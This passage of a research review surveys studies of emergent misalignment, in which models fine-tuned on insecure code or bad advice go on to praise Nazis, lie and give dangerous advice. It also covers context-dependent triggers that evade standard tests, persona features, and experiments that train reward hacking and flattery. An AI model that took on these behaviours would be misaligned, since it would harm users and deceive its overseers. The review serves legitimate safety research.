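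Liu and colleagues studied already trained models without training them further, so their results don't show that models learn better from stories. If the similarity account is right, shared narrative components could help a model apply what it learns from one story to another. A researcher could test this by switching off the features while fine-tuning a model on stories, then restoring them and checking whether the model had learned less than one fine-tuned with the features on.

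### How much the story itself contributes

Changing the content had the clearest effects in these experiments. Rewriting the advice to fit the constitution reduced misbehaviour from 19 to about 1 per cent, while the kinds of dilemma and the chat format stayed the same. Variety also helps, mainly by enabling models to use a claim in new contexts. There is fairly strong evidence that explanations help, although the more detailed ones also introduced new principles.

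The evidence for story form is much weaker. The best figure comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found a further reduction by a factor of 1.3 to 3 when they added stories, but that figure includes the effects of extra text, new situations and good examples of reasoning. A story is a convenient way to combine these because it can show what a character considers and why they reject the alternatives, but a well-written case study could do the same without a plot.

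A researcher could separate the effects of story form and explanation by writing each of several thousand decisions in four ways: as a story or a report, with or without the reasons for the decision. The versions would need the same facts, similar lengths and the same range of situations. If stories with reasons and reports with reasons worked equally well, and both worked better than the versions without reasons, explanation would account for the benefit. If stories worked better than reports both with and without reasons, that would be the first good evidence that the story form itself helps.

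Linking events into a coherent account might improve some outcomes and worsen others. Sun and colleagues' stepping-stone texts reduced spill-over, and a story that prepares the reader for a surprising event might do the same. But when Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one fixed biography per person, the models usually failed to answer questions that gave only the person's name. A model trained on many copies of one story could likewise learn to continue the plot but be unable to answer direct questions about what a character did.

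## When training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

Anthropic's advice and stories improved a model's behaviour in situations they did not describe. Harmful training text can have an equally broad effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

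Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned in this sense if it acts or gives advice in ways its developers and users would consider harmful. Most of the trained model's answers were still acceptable. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that in the original study 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

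### The same code in a different context

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

The class control shows that the insecure code alone does not explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that the effect depends on what the answer implies about its author. Someone who hides a flaw from a user who wants working code seems malicious or at least indifferent, unlike someone who supplies a flawed example to a teacher.

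Bayes' rule can express this idea. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a malicious programmer inserts an unrequested flaw half the time and a helpful programmer does so once in a hundred times. Seeing such a flaw then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If a teacher asks for the flaw, both programmers will probably supply it, so it is hardly any evidence of which one wrote the code. The experiment doesn't show that training carries out this calculation.

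The class context changed how widely the training affected behaviour, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained with that context wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the context made the flawed code less surprising, so the model learned less from it.

However, at least in GPT-4.1, the control's class context tied some of the misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and put the standard questions inside a request for class materials. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time with that wording and almost never without it. A model trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3 per cent.

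Mixing in harmless data had a similar result. When the training set was 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o seemed almost entirely well behaved on the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes that contained poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

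Emergent misalignment also doesn't appear in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it in both training runs. Those two models were very large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters.

### A familiar character or a side effect

One explanation is that the model learned many personas, or characters it can act out, from pretraining text by many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes a malicious or reckless persona more active, because that persona makes the insecure answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The same persona also affects the model's answers about money, medicine and politics.

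The other explanation applies the similarity account to behaviour. Some of the weights that help the model write insecure code also affect its answers to unrelated questions, so training that changes those weights changes the answers as a by-product. On this account, the model need not encode anything like a character.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart in their extreme forms. A persona is also something that many answers share, so evidence of a shared direction in the weights or activations supports both explanations. To support the persona explanation specifically, an experiment has to show that the shared structure existed before fine-tuning, that it represents a kind of speaker, and that the broad behaviour depends on it.

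### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in each of eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

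They then used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. To find the features involved in misalignment, they compared activations before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 features that had become more active, and added each one to the original model. The ten that caused the most misalignment included one that responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

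This is causal evidence that the features can control the behaviour. The case for calling them personas is weaker, because it rests on reading the texts that activate them most. Several of the ten features seem to concern sarcasm, understatement or fiction more than any one character. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did increase errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways, so it would be too simple to describe the change as a single switch to an evil character.

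Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the model could draw on behaviour it already encoded, because a reward is only a number and contains much less information than a written answer. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

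The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. A model misaligned by insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers after retraining on only about 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

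In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the persona explanation, but a feature can respond strongly to a text that did little to create it. Retraining without such stories would better test where the features come from.

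### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues chose their features by studying models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker.

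At each layer, the model represents a token with 5,120 numbers. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf found four main directions in which these numbers differed between the two readings. The four directions for an area form a subspace. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces of the same size. By the same measure, the part they shared overlapped by only 0.18 with directions for writing style, so it didn't simply represent a reckless tone.

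If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, a researcher can remove their subspace from the activations h by computing

h′ = h − UUᵀh

For example, removing the first direction from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The model can still use the second number but has lost whatever the first one represented. Nadaf removed the subspace in this way throughout fine-tuning on reckless advice. In a separate test, he added the subspace's signal to the original model while it answered questions.

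| Experiment | Misaligned answers (%) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reckless advice | 27.7 | – |
| Subspace removed from activations throughout training | 0.0 | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Signal added to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4 | No misalignment with a random signal |
| Subspace removed from the gradients for the weights | 26.6 | 26.7% without the removal |

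Together, the first three rows are strong evidence that a structure present before fine-tuning can carry broad misalignment. The gradient result is harder to interpret. It shows that the weights do not have to change along these directions. Training might instead change earlier computations so that they activate existing persona directions more often. But Nadaf also trained fewer of the model's weight matrices in the gradient experiment than in the activation experiment, so the place where the projection was applied is not the only difference between them.

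The fall to zero may also have happened because the model failed to learn the narrow task. With the subspace removed, its score for giving the reckless advice it was being trained to give fell from 0.90 to 0, and a model that can't learn the bad behaviour would not be expected to spread it. Nadaf acknowledges that removing the subspace may have taken away the model's ability to portray any bad character. When he removed it only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third, so other parts of the model must also contribute once training is over.

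He also examined the first weight update that insecure code would cause, and compared it with the update for the same code in a class context. The update for unrequested flaws pushed the model about 7 per cent harder towards misaligned answers than the class-context update did. Each weight moves by the same amount in this first step, so a larger loss can't explain the difference. But an update from harmless chat pushed harder in that direction than either. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and those trained with the class context gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the reverse of the order Betley's team found. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the persona subspace than about why the class control worked in GPT-4o.

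These results all come from one model that developers had already trained to be a helpful assistant. The subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but it could have formed during pretraining or assistant training.

### Predicting which questions will bring out the change

A misaligned model may answer some questions harmfully and others well. If prior knowledge determines where the new behaviour appears, researchers should be able to predict some of this variation before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to do so with two Qwen models of 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the models' activations on each test question and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 randomly chosen directions. They then used a linear model to predict from these measurements how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning.

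On questions not used to fit the linear model, its predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation. Results fell in this range whether the activations came from the pretrained model or the later assistant version. However, the activations also contain information about a question's topic and wording, so the linear model might have learned mainly that some topics give more opportunity for harm, which would not require a persona.

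Zhang and colleagues also compared the misaligned models' scores with those of the pretrained model on the same questions. The average correlation was about 0.3 at most, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. They point out that prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the questions on which a model misbehaved also depended on which harmful dataset it was trained on.

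Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, included the training data in their prediction. For each test question, they measured

distance = 1 − cos(question's activations, average activations of the training prompts)

using the model as it was before fine-tuning. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training prompts later received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern, at −0.07.

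This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result. Individual answers are harder to predict. For the advice datasets, open-ended questions were also closer to the training prompts, and they give a model more freedom to answer harmfully. That explanation doesn't apply to insecure code, where the researchers found no strong relation of this kind.

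They tested the role of form more directly by rewriting advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the versions written as code caused about half as much misalignment as those written as advice. Misalignment did not correspond to a single direction in the activations. In one Olmo model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical direction was unrelated to the one produced by insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it to 1.3 per cent.

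Li and colleagues conclude that the model does not simply adopt a generally evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, they found no consistent relation between distance and harm, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. This counts against a persona that behaves the same way in every context. A persona that some contexts activate more strongly could still produce their results, and would fit Dubiński and colleagues' fishing trip example.

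### Changing what the model learned in pretraining

Those predictions took the pretrained model as it was, so they couldn't show what would happen if it had learned something else. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, controlled what a small GPT-2 model was pretrained on by building an artificial language. Each prompt describes a series of steps. A domain determines which steps can occur, and a task determines which ones belong in the answer. Every task has two acceptable versions. For example, the answer to one task is the last step in one version and the first step in the other.

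The researchers pretrained the model from scratch, then trained it to give the first version everywhere, as a stand-in for alignment. Finally, they fine-tuned it to give the second version for one task in one domain and measured how far that habit spread to other domains. Because neither version is harmful, the experiment tests how a habit spreads but not the content of misaligned answers.

The second version made up between 32.5 and 100 per cent of the examples in the pretraining data. For the easiest task, this proportion hardly mattered, and the habit appeared in 15 to 18 per cent of answers in other domains. For the hardest task, the spread to other domains rose from about 7 to 15 per cent. It also rose from 20 to 37 per cent of the effect in the trained domain, so better learning of the trained examples doesn't fully explain the increase.

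Prior exposure can therefore make a later change in behaviour spread more widely, but its effect depends on the task. Some of the wider spread may also have been a return to behaviour learned in pretraining. A model that had seen only the second version in pretraining learned the first version during alignment, and further training may have undone that later learning more easily. The spread would then reflect forgetting as much as the extension of a familiar pattern.

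In a separate set of six tasks, the new habit spread furthest on tasks the model had already learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model handles a well-learned task in much the same way in every domain, so a change made in one domain carries over to the others. Six tasks is a small sample, and the well-learned ones may differ from the rest in other ways, but the explanation resembles Mehri and Schütze's account of why new facts generalise when they build on a well-organised relation.

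Askin and colleagues also trained ordinary language models on bad advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries about medicine, finance and sport. Misalignment generally spread more to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. Models seem to carry over a way of responding more readily than an attitude to a topic. Training on good answers to almost any of the tasks removed most of the misalignment, whichever task had caused it.

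### Closeness to the default persona

A developer might want a model to behave in a certain way only after a particular system prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that limiting the behaviour in this way is easier when the prompt brings out a persona unlike the default one, the assistant that answers when there is no system prompt. They suggest that the default persona influences behaviour in every context, while local personas mainly influence behaviour in their own contexts. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour widely.

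They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. With 15 system prompts for each behaviour, this made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they calculated

narrowness = rate in the training context − average rate in other contexts

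A model that mentions goblins in 60 per cent of answers after its training prompt and in 10 per cent after other prompts has a narrowness of 50 points. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the activations after each prompt were from those after the default prompt. This distance correlated positively with narrowness, averaging 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

To test whether closeness causes the broader spread, they first trained the model under a "playful mentor" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would under another prompt. They then taught it one of the behaviours under the playful mentor prompt. The table shows the narrowness in percentage points.

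| First stage of training | Goblins | Flattery | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor made more like the default | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor made more like an angel | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Two other personas made more alike | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Making the playful mentor more like the default had the largest effect on all three behaviours, as the model predicts. But narrowness for flattery also fell by 9 points when the first stage involved two other personas and hardly changed the mentor's distance from the default. So some of the effect on flattery may come from extra training of any kind.

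In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to protect the default persona during training by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's answers under the default prompt. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly penalised changes to a model's answers about known facts. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins after the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, the model mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers after that prompt and 39 per cent after other prompts. With the penalty, the rate after other prompts fell to 4.5 per cent, while the rate after the training prompt was 61 per cent.

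This is good evidence that preserving default behaviour can limit spread. It doesn't establish that the model has a hierarchy of personas, because the penalty directly trains the model to answer as before when there is no special prompt, and other prompts may resemble that case. The context in these experiments is a fixed system prompt, whereas in a real conversation it can build up over several turns.

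### How far one rate predicts another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the amount of bad behaviour on the training topic predicts the amount elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe advice or flattery, with many different training settings. The rates on two topics followed roughly a straight line after a probit transformation:

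Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If half the answers on the training topic are unsafe, the formula predicts that 31 per cent will be unsafe on the new topic. If 90 per cent are unsafe, it predicts 61 per cent. Lowering the slope β to 0.4 reduces the second prediction to about 50 per cent, so strong learning on the training topic spreads less when the slope is smaller.

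The researchers then fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. It predicted flattery very well (median R² of 0.94) and unsafe advice moderately well (0.67). One clear exception was OLMo, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

These predictions require less foresight than those of Zhang and colleagues, because they use the model's behaviour on the training topic after fine-tuning. Each pair of topics also needs its own line, which a researcher has to fit on models that have already had the same kind of training. A developer who knows the line can still test a new model on one topic and estimate its behaviour on another.

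Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the use of LoRA mostly moved models along the same line relating spread to learning, so when a behaviour spread less, the model had also learned it less well. Training only three layers at a time could change the slope of that line. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. For example, the slope for spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 for the last layers and 0.63 for the first. Flattery spread almost fully whichever layers were trained, which shows that the effect of layers depends on the behaviour.

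### What dispositions and facts have in common

In both kinds of experiment, a change spreads further between inputs that the model already represents similarly. Training on new places disturbed answers about real cities more when the new names resembled the cities' names, and training on insecure code or bad advice affected answers more when the questions were close to the training prompts. Both findings fit the similarity account, but neither study measured the gradients it concerns.

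The context of the training text also affects what models learn from it. Slocum and colleagues' models did not adopt false claims when a system prompt had told them to pretend, and models trained on security flaws that users had requested mostly didn't become misaligned. In each case, the context gave the model another reason to produce the same words. Behaviour can also depend on the form of a request. Jang and colleagues' models failed to give a capital when the question looked like a list, and some of Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when the question looked like their training data. A standard test can therefore miss both facts and harmful habits that a model has learned.

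In both cases, spill-over may increase when the model assigns the training text a low probability. Sun and colleagues found more priming after training on improbable keywords. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously false answers under a system prompt that asked for them, using answers written by different models. Misalignment under related prompts was greater when the answers had a higher loss before training. Answers from different models can differ in more than their probability, so this is weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' results with rewritten texts.

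A looser parallel involves which layers training changes. Dai and colleagues proposed that new facts are hard to combine when training stores them too late in the network, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spreads less when only late layers change. These similar effects could have different causes, because combining two facts requires a particular sequence of steps, while giving unsafe advice on another topic may not.

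Half-known facts are also only analogous to existing personas. Training on a half-known fact strengthens one answer, whereas a persona affects answers to questions that have no fact in common. In the experiments on facts, the closest counterpart to a persona is probably what Jang and colleagues' models learned from practice with different forms of request, because that way of responding carried over to new countries. Evidence that a model can amplify a persona therefore doesn't show that it learns new facts by amplifying old ones.

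Facts also have correct answers, so researchers can separate usable generalisation from spill-over, but they have no such standard for how far a disposition should spread. Betley's team counted broad change as a failure because the new behaviour was harmful, while Anthropic's researchers wanted the good behaviour in their advice and stories to spread as widely as possible.
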